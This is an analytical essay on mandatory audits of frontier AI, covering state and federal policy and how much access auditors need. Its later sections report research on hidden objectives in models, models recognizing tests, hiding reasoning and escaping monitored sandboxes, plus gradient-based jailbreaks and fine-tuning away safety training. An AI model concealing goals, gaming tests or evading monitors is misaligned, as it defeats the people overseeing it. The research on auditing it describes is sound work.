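Firms that depend on mandatory audits for revenue also have a reason to lobby for more of them. Blackburn's draft would forbid ideologically biased language in AI systems, and Cato warned that this would create "an AI-audit industrial complex", according to AlterNet's *'Make users numb'*.

Still, companies can capture policy without an audit mandate. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) reports that top White House officials and senior Republican aides regularly call the firm before any other outsider when considering moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans. Published standards at least let outsiders see what the industry has obtained from policymakers.

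### Different rules in every state

In its order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the White House objected to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that burdens start-ups in particular. That year, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. Thierer also quotes the Democratic governors of Colorado, Connecticut and New York expressing the same concern about a patchwork of rules.

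A company can often deal with different rules by following the strictest. For example, a developer that always reports serious incidents within New York's deadline will also meet California's longer one. This doesn't work if the rules require different things. a16z's *AI Model Facts* describes pending proposals under which a start-up would have to disclose safety data in some states, disclose copyright information in one, and add warning labels in another. So far, however, only Illinois requires outside audits of frontier developers. The problem would become serious if several states licensed their own auditors and refused to accept reports from auditors licensed elsewhere.

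Thierer also complains that one or two large states effectively regulate the whole country. This is hard to reconcile with his first complaint, about the cost of complexity, because if every developer follows California's rules, there is one national standard. It is reasonable to object that voters elsewhere had no say in that standard, but this objection concerns democracy more than the cost of complexity.

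Courts can strike down state laws that burden commerce in other states too heavily for the benefits they bring. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that judges almost never have the data to weigh those burdens and benefits well. Thierer and a16z therefore want Congress to preempt state laws, meaning to override them with federal law. But a single federal audit requirement would also end the patchwork of state laws, so the argument against that patchwork doesn't settle whether a national standard should include audits. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* favors such a requirement, with certified independent auditors and serious penalties.

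### Losing ground to China

President Trump said that without one federal standard, "China will easily catch us". Thierer says a patchwork of state laws amounts to Americans shooting themselves in the foot just as the race gets underway. The argument also has a safety version. If careful countries slow their developers, the most capable models may come from places with weaker oversight, leaving the world with less American influence and more risk.

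How much an audit matters to the race depends on whether it causes a single delay or slows research permanently. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival and would otherwise stay there. A two-week check before each release, during which research continues, would leave it about five and a half months ahead. If audits slowed its research by 5%, it would lose 1.8 months of its lead over three years and all of it over ten. Advocates of the China argument need evidence of this lasting slowdown. The Illinois law and the compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act don't require approval before each release, so they would affect the race mainly by taking up staff time.

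Audits could also protect a developer's lead over its rivals. A rival that steals a leading model's weights gains in days what took the developer months to build. An auditor who finds weak security before a thief does helps prevent this. The audit itself also has to be secure, because every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks.

Rules on sales also affect foreign competitors. The EU's duties apply to both Chinese and American providers that sell in Europe. But they don't protect American companies from Chinese rivals in other markets, and they don't apply to foreign governments' own programs.

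### Products that arrive late

Suppose an AI system for discovering drugs would save 12,000 lives a year. If a rule delays it by a month, 1,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can tell who they are, whereas the victims of an AI accident can be identified and their relatives can sue. Officials who expect blame for accidents but not for delays will be too cautious.

The libertarian magazine Reason cites AlphaFold as an example of the innovation at stake. It predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins in hours instead of years and, by Reason's account, cuts the cost of early drug discovery by 30% to 70%. The magazine quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who credits researchers' freedom to release imperfect models and improve them in the open.

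AlphaFold is a weak example against the current audit proposals, because its training used far less than 10^26 operations. Reason was criticizing a different bill, the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous AI, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The argument applies better to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which could keep a useful general-purpose model off the market for 45 days based on a preliminary finding.

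Customers can lose access even without an audit law. According to the Cato Institute, the export-control directive of June 12, 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic found the order so complex to apply that it cut off all users. Cato concludes that light regulation can help innovation if it replaces such improvised decisions. LawAI, a legal research group, describes the directive as the start of a de facto licensing regime and calls for federal legislation. The administration's later "voluntary" framework is also licensing in practice, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Critics who object that audits cause delay should compare a proposed audit with this kind of intervention, because having no government interference is no longer the realistic alternative.

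### Doubts that have little to do with growth

Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could endanger trade secrets and private records. Others object on free speech grounds. The December order directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That objection seems stronger against compulsory public statements than against showing records to an auditor in confidence, though courts could disagree.

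In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organizations take time to adopt new technology. Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a fraudster, so they would put more effort into email filters and other defenses outside the model. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few organizations, partly because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

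This case is mainly against licensing and restrictions on open models. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, harmful-incident reporting and whistleblower protection. An audit that makes claims checkable without restricting who may build a model could fit their program.

The July attack supports part of their view, since better defenses at Hugging Face would have reduced the damage whatever OpenAI did. But defenders prepare better if they know what is coming. When a model exists only inside a company, someone has to tell them what it can do, and building resilience doesn't ensure that anyone will.

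### Other sources of safety information

Critics of audit mandates usually accept that the public needs some protection. They propose, or could rely on, several other ways to get information about safety. Some of these would work well for ordinary products.

Disclosure is the simplest alternative to an audit mandate. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z proposes a short label for models, like the nutrition facts on food. It would list the model's developer, release date, the period its training data covers, intended uses, input and output types, supported languages, and license or terms. The label would cost little and would help a customer choose a translation tool, but it would not show whether a model helps people build weapons or escapes from test environments.

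The roadmap deals with those risks separately, by having a federal technical office test for them. Combined with California's duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, this would be a serious alternative to audits. The office would still need access to the models, including unreleased ones. Published claims also remain unverified, and companies can leave things out. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public knows about the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. (Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verifiers, so he has a stake in the answer.)

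Under liability law, a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to test its model, and a lawsuit can force it to hand over internal records. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues that the law should focus on people who misuse AI. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, he says, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't regulate how companies make hammers.

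The comparison works for a fraudster who uses a chatbot but is less helpful for the July attack, in which nobody told the agents to break into Hugging Face. The developer was also the user, and the harm happened during development. Someone who wants to regulate only use would have to decide whether an internal test counts as use.

Even strict liability fails when the damage exceeds what the company can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion runs a 1% risk of a $500 billion catastrophe. The expected harm to society is $5 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $200 million. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would reduce society's expected loss by $2.5 billion but the company's by only $100 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

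Liability can also discourage testing, because a worrying result may later become evidence in court. Many opponents of audits dislike broad liability too. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* quotes Thierer's criticism of the "open-ended liability provisions" in Blackburn's draft. Critics who reject both audits and developer liability have to rely heavily on the remaining options.

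Before covering a developer, insurers could require test results, inspect security and charge more for weak safeguards, which would amount to a private audit with a financial reward for passing. But with no record of AI catastrophes, an insurer can't easily estimate the risk or set the right price. For a $1 billion policy, a 1% annual chance of a full payout means expected payouts of $10 million a year, while a 0.1% chance means $1 million. The insurer also has no financial interest in damage above the policy limit, and it can exclude catastrophes altogether. Unless the law requires insurance, a rich developer can go without it.

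Governments can also set conditions as customers. A health department could refuse to buy a model until the developer provides independent test results, and other buyers might then ask for the same. The December order excluded state procurement from the preemption it recommended to Congress, so states could still use this method. But a developer can give up the contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, and procurement produces no information about a model that is not for sale.

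Sector regulators know the settings in which people use AI. A medical regulator can assess whether a diagnostic tool works on real patients, which a general AI auditor might do badly. Thierer would start with the powers that federal agencies already have and fill gaps where necessary. This makes sense for hospitals and banks, though existing rules can also be slow to adapt. a16z complains that outdated rules for validating banks' models hold back the use of AI to detect attacks. But a general-purpose research model belongs to no sector until someone uses it in one, so no hospital or bank regulator would have had a reason to examine OpenAI's prototype in July.

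### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate rejected it in July by a nearly unanimous vote, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026). Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025) reports that the White House and Republican leaders tried and failed in December to add a pause on state laws to the annual defense bill.

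President Trump then signed the order of December 11. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and set rules denying states with such laws part of their remaining federal broadband money. The order also told two other federal agencies to consider rules or policies that would preempt state laws, and asked the president's advisers to draft a national law for Congress. That draft was not to preempt state laws on child safety, most data center infrastructure or the states' own use of AI.

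An order can't repeal a state statute. The law firm Pillsbury explains that state laws stay in effect until the state changes them, federal law preempts them, or a court strikes them down. Illinois enacted its audit requirement seven months after the order.

Opposition to preemption crosses party lines. A Republican state representative from South Carolina wrote a letter against curbing state AI laws, and nearly 300 state lawmakers signed it, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also insisted on his state's right to legislate.

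By June 2026 the debate in Congress had moved toward a trade. The House discussion draft offered developers three years without state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and, in return, required audits of the largest ones. States could still regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calling preemption a "generational mistake". Cato disliked the time limit because most of the new oversight system would also expire after three years, which might leave companies with little of the certainty they wanted.

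The July FRONTIER Act still offered preemption of state laws in exchange for audits. The growth case has therefore helped make preemption central to the federal bills, but it has not kept audits out of them. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' midterm victory and think the new Congress could bring both a federal standard and tougher oversight.

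### Europe's postponed deadlines

In Europe, the growth case led lawmakers to delay parts of the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the act, in June 2026. According to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026), the resulting Regulation 2026/1744 gives developers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, 16 more months to comply, until December 2, 2027. The deadline for high-risk AI inside regulated products is August 2028. The rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026.

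ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the omnibus also simplifies some duties for smaller organizations and extends the bans on harmful uses to cover sexual deepfakes made without consent. But the main duties for high-risk systems, including risk management and human oversight, remain. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

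Her criticism is convincing even to someone who likes the original rules. Waiting until December 2027 won't make the duties any lighter if they are too heavy, and people lose 16 months of protection if the duties are sensible. The delay also favored companies that had put off complying over those that had already paid to be ready.

The omnibus has little direct bearing on audits of frontier models. For stand-alone high-risk systems, it mainly postponed self-assessment, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule.

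## How much access an auditor needs

Giving an auditor more access takes more staff time and exposes more of the developer's secrets. Lawmakers have chosen different levels of access. Illinois gives auditors documents, the FRONTIER Act would add access to staff and systems, and the European Commission can demand access to whatever the developer's own employees can use.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors miss serious problems if they can only send prompts and read the answers, and that they also need access to the model's internal workings and the records of its development. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading private models mostly just sent prompts and read the answers. Companies had lobbied against deeper access. In 2021 Google told the EU that there would always be better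 ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs.

### What each kind of access can show

With black-box access, the auditor sends the model inputs and studies its outputs. That is enough to repeat the developer's 99% refusal test with new prompts, try known tricks for getting past refusals, and measure how the product behaves for customers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats this as the minimum for an informative audit. The auditor can test the actual system rather than a description of it, use the same method on models of any design, and easily run many queries. Black-box access also carries less risk than deeper access.

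But while black-box tests can prove that a failure exists, no finite number of them can rule out failures on inputs the auditor didn't try. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers only when the prompt contains a particular sequence of eight letters. There are about 209 billion such sequences (26⁸), so an auditor trying a million a day would need about 572 years to try them all.

They also don't show which part of the product refused the requests. If a filter blocks most of the dangerous requests and the model itself would have answered them, the 99% figure doesn't show what a thief could do with the weights alone. A developer that knows the test questions can also train its model to handle them without fixing the underlying problem.

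Partial internal access, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box, adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability of each possible next word, which can reveal near misses. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of starting to comply each time it receives a request it should refuse. An auditor who tries the request 20 times and reads only the answers has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing nothing wrong, whereas one who sees the probabilities could spot the problem on the first try. But the probabilities don't show why the model might comply or which other prompts would have the same effect.

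White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change would affect the output. She can use the gradients to attack the model systematically, for example by trying to make it begin its answer to a question about nerve agents with "Sure". She uses them to estimate which changes to the prompt would make that opening more likely, makes the most promising change, then recalculates and repeats. The result is often a string of gibberish that no human tester would have tried.

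This works less well with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. They also note that researchers built several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using open-source models, then tried them on the closed ones. White-box methods therefore found weaknesses in commercial products, but the attackers didn't need those products' weights.

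Auditors can also use white-box access to study what a model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery, but a white-box auditor can train a classifier to tell from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't adapting to the difference, though the classifier may have missed something that the model uses.

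Fine-tuning, or training the model further, lets an auditor look for abilities that the developer's safety training has hidden but not removed. Researchers have undone almost all of a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. If an auditor does the same to the 99% model and it then explains how to make a toxin, the model probably already had the knowledge, and anyone who steals the weights can extract it. But if the model still gives useless answers, the auditor may have trained it badly. Developers can spend weeks or months finding the right training settings, so an auditor would benefit from asking for theirs.

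Those settings belong to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which covers code, documents, training data, internal test results and other information about how the company made and released the model. An auditor needs this access to establish whether the 99% test took place before the launch, which version was tested, and how many earlier attempts had worse results. It can also reveal unexpected problems. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. But an auditor cannot tell from records alone whether they are complete or whether the model behaves as they describe.

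The case for access to records seems stronger than the case for access to weights. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff saw agents using a software service as a message board and let the test continue. An auditor could not have learned about that decision from the weights.

### Looking for planted flaws

Researchers can test the value of access by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes such an experiment. It involved a reward model, a second model commonly used in post-training to score the assistant's answers so that the assistant learns to score well. The researchers invented a list of errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They trained a model on artificial documents that described these errors as fact, then trained it to exploit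 some of them.

The model later exploited errors it had only read about. This suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the reward model, and not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams that did not know how the model had been prepared had three days to investigate it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. They used attacks on the model's behavior, searches of the training data, and a tool that breaks activations down into recognizable concepts. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

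This is only weak evidence for deep access, because there were just four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The successful teams got both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which mattered more. The training data also included documents that plainly described the reward model's errors, which a real developer's data would rarely contain.

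A larger experiment suggests that white-box access has a smaller advantage. In *AuditBench* (2026), AI agents audited models that researchers had given hidden behaviors in several ways. Each agent made ten guesses about a model's hidden behavior and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a generous way to score an audit. The agents did best with black-box tools that structured their questioning. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behavior from artificial documents, but on another group the rate stayed at about 34%.

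How the models were prepared made a much bigger difference. Averaged across all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. That 29-percentage-point gap is more than four times the gain from white-box tools on the first group. A legislator who had seen only one of these models could have reached very different conclusions about how well audits work, depending on which model it was.

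An audit's success also depends on the type of flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test with medical models that had biases about race, gender or age. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers give a known flaw to study it.) The auditing agent found the racial biases most often and the age biases least often. Black-box audits were much more successful when the model's answers tended to express the bias openly, with a correlation of 0.79. The agent began with ten answers that displayed the bias, an advantage no real auditor would have.

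All of these auditors knew there was something to find, whereas a real auditor doesn't and may raise a false alarm or stop too early. But a human expert might get more out of white-box tools than an AI agent, which may use them poorly. *How to train your model organism* also points out that anyone with access to activations can almost certainly question the model as well, so comparing the two methods as alternatives is somewhat artificial.

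These experiments support letting auditors choose their methods, because nobody can predict which method will reveal a particular flaw, but they don't justify a law that requires every auditor to inspect the weights. A sensible rule might start by guaranteeing black-box access, fine-tuning and records, then add access to the weights when an auditor can explain what she hopes to learn from them.

### When a model recognizes the test

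Behavioral tests assume that a model behaves in the test as it would in ordinary use, and this assumption is getting weaker. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in one it recognizes as a test. If it recognizes 80% of the tests, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 1%. Running more prompts would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 5%. One limitation that Anthropic lists in its August 2026 *Risk Report* on the dangers from its own models is that the models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

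Reading a model's written reasoning has given auditors a partial remedy. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and a model that suspects a test or plans to cheat may write that down. However, models can now do a growing number of tasks without visible steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on this in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

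Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when testers tell them to, although they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

In another AISI experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions. The result is worrying mainly because of the trend. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*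 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

AISI had warned of this in May in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on interviews with 25 experts. The need to look inside the models instead is probably the best long-term argument for white-box access, though AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. In the meantime, auditors could make more use of logs from a developer's everyday work, which contains fewer cues that a model is being tested than an artificial scenario does.

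### Four levels of confidence

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problems, even if one spent a week sending prompts and the other spent months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company provides | Conclusions about a particular system | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
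| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | A broader judgment about risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Conclusions about the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to test the company's honesty | The company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

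At AAL-1, an auditor could report that the model refused 99% of her prompts, assuming the developer gave her the version it sells. At AAL-4, she would have to prove that assumption. A dishonest developer could show her a safer model, edit the logs or leave out a whole training run, so she would need a way to account for everything the company's computers had done. The methods for this, some of them cryptographic, are still immature, and no company has organized itself for such an inspection. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to run trials of AAL-3 first and AAL-4 later.

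Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, for example after the developer changes the model or the software around it. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically conduct deep reviews of slow-moving matters, such as a company's decision-making, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would run continuously on whatever changes fastest.

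A scale like this is useful because readers tend to assume that "audited" means more than it does. Its main drawback is that it reduces several kinds of access to one number. An auditor may have had access to the weights but no interviews, or the reverse, so the report should list each kind of access separately.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The August *Risk Report* gives a practical example of what access adds. In its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

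METR published its assessment on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none affected its conclusions.

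METR's best guess was that Anthropic had correctly judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low as of July 2026. But the reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for reassurance disappears as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

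METR could read some examples that were left out of the public version, and these led its reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring. One non-public document was enough to correct this, and sharing it was a much smaller concession for Anthropic than opening up its weights. But the document was still the company's own account, so METR could not learn from it what the company had missed or left out.

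METR had much deeper access for a different question, how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from August 12 to October 29, METR interviewed researchers and received internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

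Here too, the private evidence was more worrying than the public version. Anthropic had publicly described the speedup from AI as considerable but less than twofold. In the private report, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

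Even this much access left METR very uncertain. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, so the company had no settled answer to give an auditor.

Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company described these cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder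 responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check but said the details were commercially sensitive.

Redactions had mattered less in earlier exercises. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it notes. The November assessment was about the speed of research, which is of much more interest to competitors. The public may therefore learn least about the questions that companies have the strongest ordinary business reasons to keep secret.

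On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR staff members almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, along with company computers and a place to work. According to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk. A month earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

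SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank supervisors because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, and a bank can't do that to its supervisor. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of METR's staff.

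The point about revocable access is correct, and more access does not fix the problem. Working beside a company's staff every day may even make an evaluator less independent. But Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, because a company attempting that could have chosen a less critical evaluator than METR. METR's published work includes a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

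### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers have two good reasons to fear giving auditors deep access. A rival could learn how to train a better model, and a criminal or foreign government could steal the weights and run the model without its filters. An audit that led to such a theft might do more harm than the problems it was meant to find.

How much auditors add to the risk of a leak depends on where they work. Suppose 1,000 employees can reach the weights and each has a 0.01% chance per year of leaking them. The chance of at least one leak in a year is about 9.5%. Ten auditors who are equally careful and use the same computers raise it to about 9.6%. But if the auditors copy the weights to their own office, thieves have a second target, which is probably less secure. Casper and colleagues therefore want the weights to stay on the developer's servers. They add that employees may be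 a bigger danger to trade secrets than auditors, because developers regularly try to hire researchers from their competitors.

One way to keep the weights on the developer's premises is to have the auditor work there in a secure room, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. This lets her use almost any method, but it is expensive, and the developer may be able to watch what she examines. Casper and colleagues doubt that confidentiality agreements alone would restrain a visiting auditor as well as they restrain an employee, who has a job to lose. They point to financial auditing, where professional standards and the law reinforce the contract.

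Another option is remote access that lets the auditor run any analysis on the model without copying it. However, some results can reveal the weights. A layer of the model multiplies its inputs by a large grid of weights, so an auditor who sees both the inputs and the products for enough different prompts can find the weights by solving simultaneous equations. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, about 10,000 independent observations would be enough. The developer would therefore need a right to object to particular requests, and a neutral party would have to decide whether each objection was honest.

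The auditor could also write her tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would then run them on the real model and data. This protects secrets very well, but the auditor has to trust the developer to run the tests as written.

Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered clearance, so that only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If information is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could summarize or analyze it. This might work for something like a list of training techniques, but it is a poor way to look for deception because the auditor couldn't check the summary against the original.

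Testers also need secure systems. AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its agents attacked real targets in July. It tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October 1 it could resume most of its testing. The incident is a weak argument against showing auditors documents, because it involved agents on the open internet, not a leak of a company's secrets.

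These precautions reduce the risk from access enough that secrecy shouldn't block a serious audit. They don't address redactions, which keep evidence from the public after the auditor has seen it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. An official who can read the hidden passages can judge whether they protect a trade secret or only spare the company embarrassment. Illinois officials won't be able to make this judgment because they will get only the redacted copy.

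## Making test results and training records checkable

An official who reads an unredacted audit report still has to know whether the developer's evidence is genuine. If the report gives a refusal rate of 99%, she may want someone to run the test again. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be reproducible wherever feasible. A legislature that wanted to turn this into a general rule would first have to decide what someone should be able to repeat or prove:

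- An output. The same model gives the same answer to the same prompt, word for word.
- A test score. Individual answers may differ, but the refusal rate comes out close to 99% again.
- A training run. Training on the declared data with the declared settings leads to the weights that the developer sells.
- The model's identity. The model that the auditor tested is the one that customers use.

A developer could meet one of these demands and fail another. For example, it might reproduce its score for the auditor while serving customers a cheaper version of the model.

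### Why identical prompts get different answers

Answers normally vary because the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. Setting the "temperature" to zero removes this randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. Even then, identical prompts often produce different answers.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

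The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer that keeps three digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. On a shared server, the order depends on how many requests the machine processes together, because the software splits long sums differently for small and large batches. A user's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service, and when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can determine which one is chosen.

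The lab rewrote the operations so that the order of the additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers, while the deterministic version took 55 seconds, or 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how engineers built the same method into SGLang, a program for running models.

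A slowdown of 60% would be expensive for a service with millions of users but hardly matters in an audit. A rule could therefore require developers to offer auditors a deterministic mode without imposing it on customers. Even then, repeating a run exactly requires the same chips and software versions. Agents' runs are even harder to repeat, because their inputs include replies from websites, tools and other agents. To replay the July attack exactly, OpenAI would need a recording of everything Hugging Face's servers sent back.

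### Repeating a score

Auditors seldom need to reproduce a model's exact words, because most safety claims are about rates, but scores can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip version can significantly change a model's responses. Models that reason at length are the most sensitive, because a rounding difference in the first few tokens can change the chain of reasoning and the final answer.

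A rule on scores therefore needs a tolerance, which should depend on the number of prompts. Suppose two laboratories each draw 1,000 prompts from the same large pool and test a model that refuses 99% of the pool. About one time in 20, their results will differ by at least 0.9 percentage points by chance alone. A law that required agreement within 0.1 points would fail honest developers roughly three times out of four.

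A perfect score also leaves some doubt about a model's true failure rate. If the rate were 1%, the model would still pass all of 300 independent tests about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). After 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.01% requires about 30,000 tests without a failure.

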